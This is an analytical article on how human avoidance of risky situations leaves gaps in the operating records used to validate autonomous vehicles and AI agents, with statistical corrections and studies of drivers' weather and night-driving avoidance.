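# What human operators avoid, and the gap this leaves in data used to validate autonomous AI

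## How human caution shapes the records used to test AI

Before an AI system takes over a job, its developers often test it on data from people who did that job. Competent people avoid situations they expect to go badly, so the data contain few or no examples of them, and an AI system that enters such a situation does so untested. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) named this effect the "human filter" in *Credible Autonomy Safety Argumentation*, a paper about good and bad arguments for the safety of autonomous vehicles. Their example is an automated emergency braking system. Suppose the system works badly in tight curves. If drivers habitually slow down there, they seldom need it, and the fault does not show up in the field data. A driverless car might take the same curve as fast as its tyres allow, which is too fast to stop within the stretch of road it can see. It would then meet obstacles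 that the braking system cannot handle.

The example is hypothetical, and its authors say so. They describe no real braking system with this fault and no crash that it caused.

### Operating records and the "proven in use" argument

Operating records are the data people leave behind as they do a job, such as driving logs, patient records, support tickets and code changes. Validation means gathering evidence, before or during release, that a system is safe and good enough for its intended use. Operating records suit validation well in most respects because they are plentiful and come from real work, and collecting them puts nobody at extra risk.

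Engineers have long used such records to make the "proven in use" argument, which holds that a component is reliable enough to use again if it has run for a very large number of hours in the field with few safety-relevant failures. Koopman, Kane and Black trace the argument's history in *The Discounted Failure Pitfall for autonomous system safety* (2019), an excerpt from their paper. The process industry, for instance, used it to bring existing components under a newer safety standard, IEC 61508. Developers of driverless cars make the same argument when they run a car for a long time with a safety driver, who sits at the wheel ready to take control, and then remove the driver because little went wrong.

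This inference requires both a long record and a new use that resembles the old one. Ariane 5 flight 501 failed after the rocket's builders reused an inertial navigation system from Ariane 4 because it had performed well there. They had left in software functions that the new rocket did not need so that they would not have to requalify the component.

A failure must also be reported to appear in the record. Operators often do not report a malfunction that a backup caught, because reporting takes effort and no harm resulted. If engineers then remove the backup because the record shows no losses, they may be removing what prevented them. Koopman and colleagues see parts of this pattern in the accidents of the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine. A careful operator also acts as a backup, but when an operator slows down before a bend, nobody logs it as a failure that a person prevented.

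### Three separate claims

The 2019 text on the human filter makes three claims that require different evidence. The braking example illustrates the claim that operating records lack the situations people avoid. An avoided situation is one that competent people rarely or never enter because they expect it to go badly. Their exposure to it (how often they meet it) stays close to zero however large the record grows. To test this claim, a researcher has to find out where people chose not to go and what they chose not to do, which a record of completed work seldom includes.

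Koopman, Kane and Black also argue that people and machines find different situations hard. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, has a typology of pre-crash scenarios that is a natural source of tests, but a driverless car could handle all of them and still fail often in ordinary traffic that people manage without trouble. Koopman reports in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* that his team found an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training had included neither rain nor construction zones. Drivers have no special difficulty with yellow, so testers working from a list of human crashes would have been unlikely to think of testing for it.

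This claim does not depend on avoidance. Ordinary driving logs can contain plenty of people in yellow, so a developer can close part of the gap by sampling ordinary driving as well as crashes. Avoidance does sometimes contribute to the same gap, though. Koopman mentions that high-visibility vests go missing when training avoids construction zones.

The text also claims that a component's good history may depend on the person who used it. ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, rates each hazard by its severity, exposure and controllability, and the controllability rating assumes a competent driver who can react. The more a driver can do about a malfunction, the less strict the requirements for the component generally are. Koopman and colleagues list things that designers have expected drivers to do, including pressing hard on the brake pedal when power assistance fails,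 controlling the car after a tyre bursts, and even finding the way by starlight after the lights fail at speed. Without a driver, the software has to do all of this, and its developers may never have seen the analysis that assumed a driver would.

*Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Latronico, 2019) applies similar reasoning to road tests. The test car and its human supervisor form one system, so the observed failure rate includes the car's failure rate multiplied by the rate at which the supervisor fails to rescue it. With invented numbers, a car that makes a dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles, under a supervisor who misses one mistake in 500, produces a visible failure every 500,000 miles, compared with every 1,000 miles without the supervisor.

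The 2019 passage is based on what its authors learned from seeing many safety arguments, both credible and faulty. They did not measure how often the human filter hides a fault or how serious the hidden faults are.

### Four forms of avoidance

People keep situations out of a record in several ways, and each leaves a different trace. Examples below that cite no source are illustrations, not reported cases.

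People often avoid risky situations entirely. A driver who sees water across the road turns back. A surgeon does not offer an operation to a patient too frail to survive it. A software engineer does not alter a live database during the busiest hour of the day. The records therefore contain no drive through the water, no operation and no failed change. An AI system has no such reluctance unless its developers build it in. In *Five Rules of the Road for Automated Vehicle Success*, Yoshida and Koopman cite news reports of robotaxis driving into floodwater.

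Early action, taken before harm occurs, is harder to spot because the situation does appear in the record, with a good outcome. A ward team treats a suspected infection at the first sign, the patient recovers, and the chart looks like that of someone who was never in much danger. An engineer notices a disk filling up and clears space an hour before the service would have stopped. Koopman describes seeing a person at the side of the road and a dog in the middle of it, and slowing down because something felt wrong. The dog was on its hind legs, straining against a cable leash that he could not see. Had he driven between them, he would have caught the leash and dragged the dog, but a log of the drive would show only a car slowing down.

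The verdict on a crash can depend on whether it takes into account what a driver does before a hazard is visible. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near an elementary school in Santa Monica during drop-off. The child had minor injuries. Waymo said that a human driver would probably have hit the child at a higher speed. The company appears to rely on a model of an attentive, unimpaired driver who reacts once the conflict is visible. In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, Koopman objects that this model leaves out how a careful driver would slow down before the child came into view, because children are arriving at a school. The criticism of the model is fair, but it does not settle the case because, as Koopman acknowledges, outsiders did not know whether the car had already adapted its driving to the surroundings.

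People also keep a tool away from work they do not trust it with. A driver switches off lane-keeping assistance at roadworks, or a doctor ignores a dosing calculator for a patient unlike those it was designed for. The tool's record then covers only the work that people gave it. Developers make similar choices for whole fleets. An article from the World Economic Forum (2018) contrasted human crash statistics, which cover all sorts of roads and weather, with the data on self-driving cars. Much of the self-driving data came from western US states, often in good weather, and large amounts came from multi-lane highways with traffic in one direction.

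In *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a customer service field experiment at Alibaba, some agents who received a generative AI tool did not use it, so the researchers estimated the effect of access separately from the effect of use. Results from only the chats in which agents used the tool would reflect the agents' choices as well as the tool's performance. However, uneven use alone does not show that agents avoided using the tool with difficult customers, which the human filter would require.

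Finally, people decline a task or stop partway. A coach driver pulls into a service area to wait out fog. An anaesthetist calls off an operation when the patient's blood pressure drops. An engineer closes a ticket with a note that the change is too risky, or rolls back a half-finished migration. The record includes the start of the task but not what would have happened if the person had carried on. If a developer builds a test only from completed tasks, the test leaves out the start as well. A takeover, in which a human supervisor takes control from an automated system, also cuts the record short, because nobody learns what the system would have done.

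### How the effect differs from similar errors

This gap most closely resembles survivorship bias. In the well-known story, Allied analysts in the Second World War studied damage on returning aircraft and were tempted to add armour where they saw the most holes, but aircraft hit elsewhere had not returned. An opinion piece in ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International applies the story to the familiar figure that human error causes 95% of accidents. Its author, who once told the press "Remove the Human, Remove the Accident", now thinks this was wrong because crash data leave out the accidents that did not occur.

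The comparison with lost aircraft works only up to a point, because those aircraft did fly and somebody could in principle have found the wrecks, whereas a drive that a driver decided not to make has no log to find. Declined and abandoned tasks are a borderline case. They do leave traces, so a dataset that keeps only finished work has survivorship bias in the ordinary sense.

Events that are merely rare go missing for want of data, and more data will bring them in. Koopman and colleagues work out how much a developer would need to show that a car is as safe as human drivers. If *M* is the average distance between fatal crashes that the car has to match, and *r* is the number of fatal crashes during the test, then the required test distance is

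*T* = χ²(α, 2*r* + 2) × *M* / 2,

where χ² is the value of the chi-square distribution at confidence level α with 2*r* + 2 degrees of freedom. The United States had 1.18 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 2016, which makes *M* about 85 million miles. For 95% confidence the car must cover 255 million miles with no fatal crash, 403 million with one, or 535 million with two.

Those distances are enormous but finite, whereas no amount of human driving will provide data on a situation that drivers never enter. Such situations can still be common, as roadworks are. Koopman and colleagues point out that simulation lets developers gather a substantial part of their data on rare events with ordinary, human-driven cars. That should work for things that happen to a driver, such as an unexpected animal on a motorway, but it will work much less well for things that drivers avoid.

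Records also go out of date. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Koopman (2025) warned that every software update and every change in the operating environment may invalidate earlier experience. Newer data help with that problem but do little about the gap left by human caution, which is present from the day of collection and will recur if the same people work in the same way. How much the gap distorts an estimate of safety depends on how often the new system enters the missing situations and how often it fails in them.

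### Uptake since 2019

Engineers and researchers have taken up parts of the idea, mostly without using its name. In *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman*, Koopman (2023) told a US House subcommittee that he was the primary author of UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles. UL, which publishes the standard, says it addresses the lack of a human operator who can act when something fails. Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* describes the bulk of it as a long list of principles, risks and pitfalls to consider. However, the scope statement that ANSI reproduces excludes how much human operators reduce or add risk by driving or supervising. A developer needs to know this to tell how much of a good test record is due to the supervisor.

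*A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) includes, among its flawed arguments for small drones, the claim that a drone is safe because its last 100 flights went without problems. Its objection is that past success does not guarantee future safety, which is a general point and does not address the flights that a pilot decided not to make. In *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe four ways in which operating data fail to support a comparison between systems: the events counted may not represent the ability in question, exposure may be undefined, conditions of use may differ, or the recording process may itself create differences. Human avoidance could affect exposure or conditions, but it is not one of the four.

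*VITAL* (2026), a framework for validating AI agents in drug development, treats human review as a safeguard that workload, incomplete information or too much trust in automation can weaken. It therefore calls for direct tests of when review happens, how well it works and how it can fail.

In 2019, Koopman and his co-authors defined an edge case as a rare situation that still needs specific attention in design. *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance* (Koopman, 2026) applies the term more broadly, to anything that training insufficiently addressed, however common, in AI for physical systems such as robotaxis, medical devices and household robots. Under the new definition, situations that people avoid, situations that are rare and situations that developers overlooked are all the same kind of gap. This suits an engineer who has to deal with the failure, but it is less helpful to someone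 deciding whether to collect more human data, because that decision depends on why the situation was missing.

In June 2026 he told a conference that there is "a big misunderstanding that testing gets you safety" (James, 2026, *Testing alone is not enough to improve embodied AI safety*). He has also pointed out that a gap matters more in a fleet than in a single driver. When a power cut hit San Francisco in December 2025, hundreds of Waymo robotaxis stalled. He explained to Yoshida, in *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?*, that human drivers each react differently, while cars with the same software fail in the same way at the same time. A blackout is a rare event rather than one that drivers had avoided, but his explanation applies to both kinds of event.

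## Theory: how missing situations distort an estimated failure rate

A system's failure rate depends on what it meets as well as on how well it copes. To separate the two, an engineer can sort the system's work into kinds of situation so that every case belongs to exactly one kind. Let *a*ᵢ be the system's exposure to kind *i*, as a share of all its cases, and let *q*ᵢ be the share of those cases in which it fails. Its overall failure rate is

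*Q* = Σ *a*ᵢ*q*ᵢ,

where Σ means adding up the products for every kind.

*Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) applies this sum to software that shuts down a nuclear reactor when something goes wrong, with types of plant incident as the kinds. At the Sizewell B power station, engineers put such software through 5,000 simulated incidents to support a claim that it would fail in no more than 1 in 1,000 incidents. The standard calculation assumes that each type of incident makes up the same share of the tests as of the incidents at the plant. The National Academies' *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1999) similarly requires tests of software in general to represent all possible scenarios of use at their true frequency.

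Reactor testers choose their own mix of incidents, but an engineer who tests on operating records takes over the mix that people left behind. Let *h*ᵢ be people's exposure to kind *i*. An engineer who runs the system on a fair sample of the records and counts its failures will estimate

*R* = Σ *h*ᵢ*q*ᵢ.

The failure rates in this sum are the system's own, so any error comes from exposure alone. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) illustrates the effect with an imaginary classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester with 900 pictures of cats and 100 of dogs measures an accuracy of 94%, and a colleague with the opposite mix measures 86%, even though both score every picture correctly. In Germany, where there are about three dogs to every four cats, the classifier would be right 90.7% of the time.

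### An invented example

Suppose a software agent (an AI model that carries out tasks by using tools such as a command line) takes over maintenance work from a team of engineers. In this invented example, the engineers' work is 99% routine and 1% difficult. In the agent's work, 0.5% is a third kind of task that the engineers never do, such as altering a live database during the busiest hour of the day.

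| Kind of task | Share of human work | Share of agent's work | Agent's failure rate | Agent's failures per million tasks, human mix | Agent's failures per million tasks, its own mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 99% | 98.5% | 1 in 100,000 | 9.9 | 9.85 |
| Difficult | 1% | 1% | 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 10 |
| Avoided | 0% | 0.5% | 1 in 20 | 0 | 250 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | | 19.9 | 269.85 |

An engineer working from the records would expect about 20 failures in a million tasks, or 0.002%. The agent actually fails about 270 times, or 0.027%, which is 13.6 times the expected rate. Tasks that make up 0.5% of its work account for 93% of its failures.

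Tasks that people avoid make up 0.5% of the agent's work, and people's records contain that much more routine work instead. Estimating the agent's failure rate from those records therefore gives the same result as treating the avoided tasks as routine. The estimate is too low by 0.5% × (1/20 − 1/100,000), or about 0.025 percentage points. This error grows in proportion to the share of the agent's work that consists of avoided tasks. If that share were 1%, the agent's true failure rate would be 0.052%.

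Some risk formulas omit this effect. In *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, Srivastava and Sah (2026) calculate expected loss by multiplying the probability that a system fails, the probability that a failure leads to harm at a given level of automation, and the expected severity of the harm. They assume that the level of automation does not affect the probability of failure. In the example it does, because the same agent fails in 0.002% of tasks when engineers choose them and in 0.027% when nobody does. They acknowledge that their assumption may not hold, for instance if automated systems handle so many decisions that more edge cases come up. It would also not hold if the mix of tasks changed while the volume stayed the same.

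### Outcomes that people changed

So far the engineer has known how the agent itself performs on each kind of recorded task. Often the records contain only what happened when a person did the work, and that person may have taken early action. An engineer who reads the good outcome as the one the agent would have had makes a second error. Let *r*ᵢ be the failure rate that the records show for kind *i* with people in charge. The estimate is now Σ *h*ᵢ*r*ᵢ, and its distance from the true rate has two parts:

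*Q* − Σ *h*ᵢ*r*ᵢ = Σ (*a*ᵢ − *h*ᵢ)*q*ᵢ + Σ *h*ᵢ(*q*ᵢ − *r*ᵢ).

The first sum on the right is the error from exposure, and the second is the error from early action.

Suppose the engineers in the example act early in a tenth of difficult tasks, perhaps by clearing disk space before they start. As a result, only 1 in 10,000 of their difficult tasks goes wrong, compared with 1 in 1,000 for the agent. Both fail at the same rate in routine tasks. Using the engineers' outcomes to estimate the agent's failure rate then lowers the estimate from 0.002% to 0.0011%, and the true rate is about 25 times higher. Early action adds little to the total error here, but it could be the larger part with other figures. If the agent failed in 1 in 20 difficult tasks because it never took the early step, early action would cause an error of 0.05 percentage points, twice the error from exposure.

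*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes the same difficulty for an automatic monitor that can overrule a car's driving software. If the monitor lets the car carry on and nothing else intervenes, later data show whether that was right. If it brakes, a safe outcome does not show that braking was necessary, since the braking may have changed what happened next. An assessor has to estimate what would have happened without the braking, using data logged before the intervention and a model of how the car and perhaps other road users would have moved. Salako and Muhammad caution that the answer depends on the model and may not be definitive. When a human acts early, the alternative is harder to reconstruct because nobody logs the action as an intervention.

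The same paper examines logs that record when a classifier failed but not whether it raised a false alarm or missed a danger. Assessors who use such logs in a way they believe is cautious can still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. This result concerns missing detail about failures that occurred. The paper does not model failures that a person prevented, which are a further gap.

*Identification Problems in the Social Sciences* (Manski, 1992) calls the two problems extrapolation and selection. Extrapolation means predicting an outcome under conditions that never occur in the data. Selection means that the conditions occur but the outcome is missing for some cases. Situations that operators avoid require extrapolation, while early action by operators creates a selection problem, and solving one problem does not solve the other.

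### Reweighting the records

If the records contain some cases of every kind, an engineer can correct the mix by importance weighting, which gives each recorded case of kind *i* a weight of *a*ᵢ/*h*ᵢ. The human exposure then cancels out, because *h*ᵢ × (*a*ᵢ/*h*ᵢ) × *q*ᵢ = *a*ᵢ*q*ᵢ, and the weighted sum equals the true failure rate. Both of Wiesbrock's testers could have reached 90.7% this way. A tester with no pictures of dogs would have measured 95% and could not have corrected it, because there would have been no dog cases to reweight.

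The method therefore requires overlap, meaning that *h*ᵢ must be above zero wherever *a*ᵢ is. The same condition applies to actions. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (Khan, Saveski and Ugander, 2023) examines how to judge a new decision rule from data collected under an old one. Researchers use the same approach to estimate the results of AI treatment policies from patient records. Here the weight is the probability that the new rule takes an action divided by the probability that the old rule took it, so it becomes infinite if the old rule never did. Having the old rule try every action at random would guarantee overlap, but Khan and colleagues point out that this can be unethical or too expensive where some actions are undesirable. Careful people also avoid those actions, so overlap is most likely to be missing where a failure would do the most harm.

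Sorting situations into broad kinds can hide a lack of overlap. If "database changes" counts as one kind, the records may contain thousands of them, all made in quiet hours, and the engineer will not notice that busy hours are missing. A similar problem affects the method in Bishop's *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* (2002), which adjusts a limit on a program's failure rate according to how often each piece of code runs. Bishop concedes that the adjustment would be wrong if a piece of code ran as often as before but received more troublesome inputs.

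Sorting cases into narrower kinds reduces the danger. One kind in Salako and Muhammad's illustration covers only dry daytime driving at urban junctions with traffic lights, at 10–15 metres per second, with a single version of the software. But narrower kinds contain fewer cases, and some end up with none.

Susmann, McClean and Díaz (2025), in *Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds*, distinguish cases that cannot occur in the data from cases that can occur but are very rare. With rare cases, a correct estimate is still possible in principle, but it usually has a very large variance, meaning it would differ widely from one dataset to the next.

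Suppose the engineers in the example do take on the avoided kind of task, but only once in a million tasks. Ten million records then hold about ten such tasks, each with a weight of 0.005/0.000001, or 5,000. The agent fails 1 in 20 of these tasks, so the chance that it passes all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The weighted estimate is then 0.002%, no better than the uncorrected one. There is a 32% chance of exactly one failure, which counts as 5,000 failures and raises the estimate to 0.052%, nearly twice the true rate. Two failures raise it to about 0.10%. The method gives the true rate of 0.027% on average, but no single result in this example comes close to it.

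For *n* records, the variance of the weighted estimate is approximately

(1/*n*) × Σ *a*ᵢ²*q*ᵢ/*h*ᵢ.

Human exposure is in the denominator, so the variance grows without limit as people enter a kind of situation less and less. In the example, the avoided kind contributes 1.25 to the sum, and everything else contributes about 0.00002. With ten million records, the standard error (the square root of the variance) is 0.035 percentage points, which is more than the true failure rate.

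The engineer may not notice, because if the ten tests show no failure, the standard error calculated from the data is only about 0.00014 percentage points, which makes the 0.002% estimate look very precise.

A sounder calculation counts only the useful tests. To find that number, Bishop and Povyakalo divide the total number of tests by the largest ratio of new exposure to old. That ratio is 5,000 here, so ten million records count as only 2,000 tests. The engineer can check this by drawing a sample with the agent's mix of tasks. A sample that includes all ten avoided tasks can hold only 20 difficult and 1,970 routine ones. Ten tests without a failure rule out only failure rates above 26%, at 95% confidence. The avoided tasks could therefore still add up to 0.13 percentage points to the overall failure rate.

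The weights also depend on how often the agent encounters each type of situation, which is not in records of human work. Bishop and Povyakalo consider testers who believe that one type makes up one in a million incidents but cannot rule out 1 in 10,000. The testers' upper limit for the failure rate could then be about 100 times too low.

### Worst-case bounds when there are no cases

If people never enter a situation, there is nothing to weight, but an engineer can still set limits, because a failure rate must lie between 0 and 1. Manski's approach is to split the quantity into a part that the data determine and a part that they do not, and to fill in the unknown part first with its lowest possible value and then with its highest. In the example, routine and difficult tasks contribute 0.002% between them. The avoided tasks contribute nothing if the agent never fails in them and 0.5% if it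 always does. Hence

0.002% ≤ *Q* ≤ 0.502%.

The true rate of 0.027% lies within these limits, and the estimate from the records lies at the low end. The distance between the limits equals the share of the agent's situations that are of the kind operators avoid. A developer who has no idea how often the agent will enter such situations cannot set an upper limit below 100%.

Early action by people widens the range. If they acted early in a tenth of difficult tasks, and nobody knows how the agent would have done without that help, the outcome is unknown in another 0.1% of tasks and the upper limit rises to about 0.6%.

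The bounds are even wider for long tasks. *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins* (2023) applies Manski's bounds to sequences of actions, where the data show a sequence's outcome only if that exact sequence was recorded. If the agent and an engineer would choose the same action 90% of the time at each step, independently of the other steps, they would follow the same course in only 12% of 20-step tasks, even without the compounding errors that occur when a system imitates people. The lower bound on the failure rate counts the other 88% as successes, and the upper bound counts them as failures.

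*Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies* (2023) applies such bounds to real peer-review decisions to estimate how other ways of assigning reviewers to papers would have worked out. For assignments with no usable data, it fills in the lowest and then the highest score the review form allows for measures such as the reviewer's expertise.

In the maintenance example, the upper limit is about 250 times the lower one. To narrow the range, the developer has to assume a limit on how often the agent fails in avoided situations. An overall rate below 0.01%, for example, requires the agent to fail in at most 1.6% of avoided tasks, or about 1 in 62. The records cannot show that it does, so the developer needs staged tests, a simulation or an engineering argument.

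A modest assumption is that the agent does no better in avoided tasks than in difficult ones. This raises the lower limit from 0.0020% to 0.0025% but does not change the upper limit, so it is of little use for showing that the agent is safe.

Khan and colleagues instead assume smoothness, meaning that the average outcome changes by at most a set amount, *L*, per unit of distance between cases. Suppose the risk of a database change depends on how busy the database is, on a scale from 0 to 1. The busiest recorded tasks are at 0.6, where the agent fails 1 in 1,000, and the avoided tasks are at 0.8. If *L* is 0.5, the failure rate at 0.8 is at most 0.001 + 0.5 × 0.2, or about 10%, and the upper limit on the overall rate falls from 0.5% to about 0.05%. In tests on two partly synthetic datasets, their method produced valid bounds that were narrower than would have been possible without the smoothness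 assumption.

The weak point is the value of *L*. Assuming that similar cases have similar outcomes is not enough, as Manski explained in 1992, because that leaves open how similar they have to be. Two models can fit all the records equally well but make completely different predictions for situations outside them, and no test on the records will show which is wrong. Assuming smoothness is particularly risky where there is a threshold. For example, a car may run normally in shallow water but stall as soon as the water reaches its air intake.

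Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, restates his "Law of Decreasing Credibility", which says that conclusions become less credible as the assumptions behind them get stronger. He uses the term "wishful extrapolation" for going beyond the data on assumptions that researchers cannot defend. The usual objection to his bounds is that they are too wide to be useful. He reports that the statistician William Cochran reached the same conclusion in 1977 about a similar proposal for surveys with missing answers.

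The objection has some force here, because few people could decide whether to release an agent knowing only that its failure rate is between 0.002% and 0.5%. But the calculation does show that nearly all of the uncertainty comes from half a per cent of the agent's tasks, so further testing of routine work would be a poor use of money.

The more common solution is to drop the cases without overlap and estimate a result for the rest. Susmann and colleagues object that this changes the question being answered. In the example, it gives a correct figure of 0.002% for 99.5% of the agent's work but no information about the tasks that cause most of its failures. The estimate is a reasonable answer only if the developer can keep the agent out of those tasks.

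### When the bias vanishes or reverses

The error from exposure disappears if the agent stays out of the same situations as people, and shrinks if it avoids only some of them. If the agent declined nine out of ten of the tasks people avoid and did routine ones instead, its true failure rate would be 0.0045%, about 2.3 times the estimate from the records. Operating limits, the conditions in which a system is approved to work, are meant to keep the agent out of these situations. They work only if the agent recognises such a situation before committing to it, and records that contain no such situations cannot show whether it does.

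The error also vanishes if the agent enters avoided tasks but fails in them as rarely as in routine ones. This is quite possible, because people avoid some work that is tiring or might injure them, and neither reason need apply to software. Similarly, early action causes no error if the agent takes the same steps or others that work equally well. The developer needs separate evidence for each of these conditions, because the records would look the same if they were false.

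The bias reverses when people spend more time than the system in situations where the system would fail. For example, a test built from a drunk driver's log might hand control to the system halfway through a swerve at twice the speed limit, when no driver could prevent a crash. A system that had been driving from the start would not have got into that situation, so the test makes it look more dangerous than it is.

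In the maintenance example, suppose exhausted engineers left systems half-changed in 0.2% of recorded tasks that would otherwise have been routine, and an agent that takes over at that point fails 1 in 50 of those tasks. The estimate from the records rises to 0.006%. If the agent never leaves systems half-changed itself and also declines avoided tasks, its true rate is 0.002%, and the records overstate it threefold. If it does enter avoided tasks, its true rate is still 0.027%, about 4.5 times the estimate.

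The two biases can therefore partly cancel in the same data. Deleting the exhausted engineers' tasks from the records without adding any avoided ones makes the estimate worse, raising the ratio of the true rate to the estimate from 4.5 back to 13.6.

Bishop uses a toy program with two branches of equal length to show that a change in how a program is used can raise or lower the calculated upper limit on its failure rate. If 99% of the test runs go down one branch and users then divide their runs evenly between the two, the limit rises 17-fold. If 70% of the test runs go down one branch and all of the users' runs then go down that same branch, the limit falls to 0.81 of its earlier value.

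### Why more records of the same kind do not help

Increasing the number of records from ten million to a billion adds no examples of tasks that people avoid entirely. It does reduce the standard error of the estimate, from about 0.00014 percentage points to 0.000014, so the engineer in the example becomes more certain of a figure that is 13.6 times too low.

Manski made the general point in 1992 that larger samples sharpen the conclusions researchers can already draw but do not allow new kinds of conclusion. In his 2026 paper, he adds that only better data can reduce such problems.

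If people occasionally enter the situations they usually avoid, more records improve the estimate, but slowly. If one task in a million is of the avoided kind, it would take about 1.7 billion records to reduce the standard error of the weighted estimate to a tenth of the true failure rate. About 1,700 of those records would be of avoided tasks, and they would supply nearly all the useful information. Adding about 1,600 tests staged in avoided situations to the existing ten million records would give the same precision. So would adding about 370,000 tasks done by the agent in service, but about 100 of those would end in real failures.

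Bishop and Povyakalo give a smaller example, with 3,000 failure-free tests spread over five types of incident. Only six tests cover the rarest type. If that type makes up 0.2% of incidents in use, as it did in testing, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.1% at 95% confidence. If its share rises to 10.2%, the limit rises to 4%. Adding 300 tests of that type, a tenth of the original number, lowers the limit to 0.22%.

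Simulation allows the same approach for driving. According to *Missing Rare Events in Autonomous Vehicle Simulation*, developers often make rare and difficult scenarios more common in simulated tests than in real traffic. Importance weighting suits these tests because the dangerous cases are plentiful and have weights below one, so a single failure among them does not change the estimate much. The engineer still has to know which situations to stage and how often the system will enter them.

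## Observational studies of drivers: where, when and with what help people choose to drive

The error from exposure depends on how differently people and the new system use the roads. Bad weather is the easiest case to measure, because roadside counters record traffic on the same road in storms and on clear days. *The Mobility and Safety Impacts of Winter Storm Events* (Knapp, Smithson and Khattak, 2000) compared traffic on seven stretches of Iowa motorway during 64 winter storms with normal traffic for the same weekday, hours and month. Traffic fell by 29% on average (95% confidence interval 22% to 36%). It fell by 92% in one storm and rose in three.

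People stay off the road most when driving is most dangerous. In *Whether Weather Matters to Traffic Demand, Traffic Safety, and Traffic Flow*, Maze, Agarwal and Burchett (2005) studied traffic on a rural stretch of Interstate 35 on days with more than an inch of snow. Traffic fell by 20% when visibility was good and the wind was light. It fell by 80% when drivers could see less than a quarter of a mile and winds reached 40 miles per hour. In those conditions, the crash rate was 25 times the normal rate.

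Across 54 of the Iowa storms, Knapp and his co-authors found 5.86 crashes per million vehicle-kilometres, about 14 times the 0.41 in clear weather. They caution that they selected severe storms, that a few crashes produce a high rate when traffic is light, and that people may report more of their crashes in a storm because they need help.

A rough calculation shows how this affects an estimate of safety. Maze and colleagues estimate that winter storms affect Iowa's roads for about 5% of the year. If traffic falls by 29% in every storm, people do about 3.6% of their driving in storms, while a fleet that ignored the weather would do 5%. With a crash rate 14 times as high in storms, the fleet would crash about 13% more often per mile than people do, even if it drove as well as they do in the same weather. If instead conditions like the worst on Interstate 35 lasted for only 1% of the year and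 the weather was otherwise clear, the fleet would crash about 18% more often. Importance weighting can correct for the difference in both cases, because some people do drive in storms.

However, the storm records come from an unusual group of drivers. On Interstate 35, commercial vehicles made up a larger share of traffic in snowstorms than in clear weather, by as much as 38% to 70%, because their drivers cancelled fewer trips. People who do go out also drive more slowly. On main roads with traffic signals, speeds fall by 10% to 25% on wet surfaces and by 30% to 40% in snow or slush, according to the US Federal Highway Administration's *Road Weather Management Program*. A log of winter driving therefore contains few examples of cars travelling at their usual speed on snowy roads.

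The pattern seen in Iowa also appears in Xi'an, China. *Beyond Sunny Skies* (2026) uses private-car trip records from 2022 to 2024 and finds that each extra centimetre of snow was associated with about 5.6% less traffic that day. In 84% of the city's 120 districts, traffic was lower when more rain or snow fell, after allowing for weekdays and holidays.

Traffic counts do not show why people didn't drive. Some stay at home because they are afraid of the road, but others take a train, wait for a storm to pass or find that the road is closed. The reason makes no difference when estimating a failure rate, since the driving is missing from the data either way. It matters more to an engineer who wants to know whether a system would fail in those conditions.

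### What older drivers say and what they do

Researchers can use questionnaires to ask drivers about their motives, and most of this research concerns older people. The AAA Foundation, a US road-safety charity, runs a long-term study called LongROAD, which enrolled drivers aged 65 to 79 at five American sites and put recorders in their cars. The foundation's *Does Older Adults' Self-Regulation of Driving Improve Safety?* (2024) covers 2,363 of them. Drivers counted as avoiding a situation only if they did so because they were aware that their ability was declining. By that measure, 53% avoided driving at night in bad weather, 42% avoided bad weather in general and 33% avoided driving at night. About 20% avoided rush hour, 10% left turns (which cross oncoming traffic in the United States) and 8% motorways.

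Night driving is also what people tend to give up first. Vivoda, Molnar and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Nighttime to Rush Hour Avoidance as Initial Driving Self-Regulation Behaviors*, studied LongROAD drivers who avoided only one of four situations for this reason. Of these drivers, 59% avoided driving at night, 26% avoided rush hour, 11% avoided unfamiliar areas and 5% avoided motorways.

Some of the figures depend heavily on whether drivers are asked about their motive. An earlier LongROAD brief, the AAA Foundation's *Objectively Derived and Self-Reported Measures of Driving Exposure and Patterns* (2019), reports whether 2,131 drivers tried to avoid certain situations for any reason. It found that 56% tried to avoid rush hour, nearly three times the share who did so because of declining ability. For night driving, the two shares were almost the same, at 36% and 33%. The samples and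 questions differ a little, but many people seem to avoid rush hour because it is tiresome and night driving because they see badly.

The 2019 brief also compares the answers with a year of satellite positioning data from the same cars. Drivers said they covered 121 miles in a normal week, but the recorders logged 198. Although 56% said they tried to avoid rush hour, 16.6% of all trips took place during it, which the researchers defined as four hours each weekday. If trips were spread evenly over 16 waking hours a day, about 18% would fall in those hours, so the stated avoidance had little effect on when the group drove.

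Drivers' answers matched the recordings better when the researchers compared one driver with another. For each extra percentage point of trips a driver made at night, the odds of claiming to avoid night driving fell by about 10%, and the figure for motorways was similar. Molnar, Charlton and colleagues (2013), in *Self-regulation of driving by older adults*, had found similar partial agreement for night driving, unfamiliar areas and fast roads among 156 drivers aged 75 or over in Melbourne. In the American data, people who said they avoided unprotected left turns (those where no signal holds back oncoming traffic) did not make fewer left turns relative to right turns. This may be a measurement error, because the recorders could not distinguish protected from unprotected turns.

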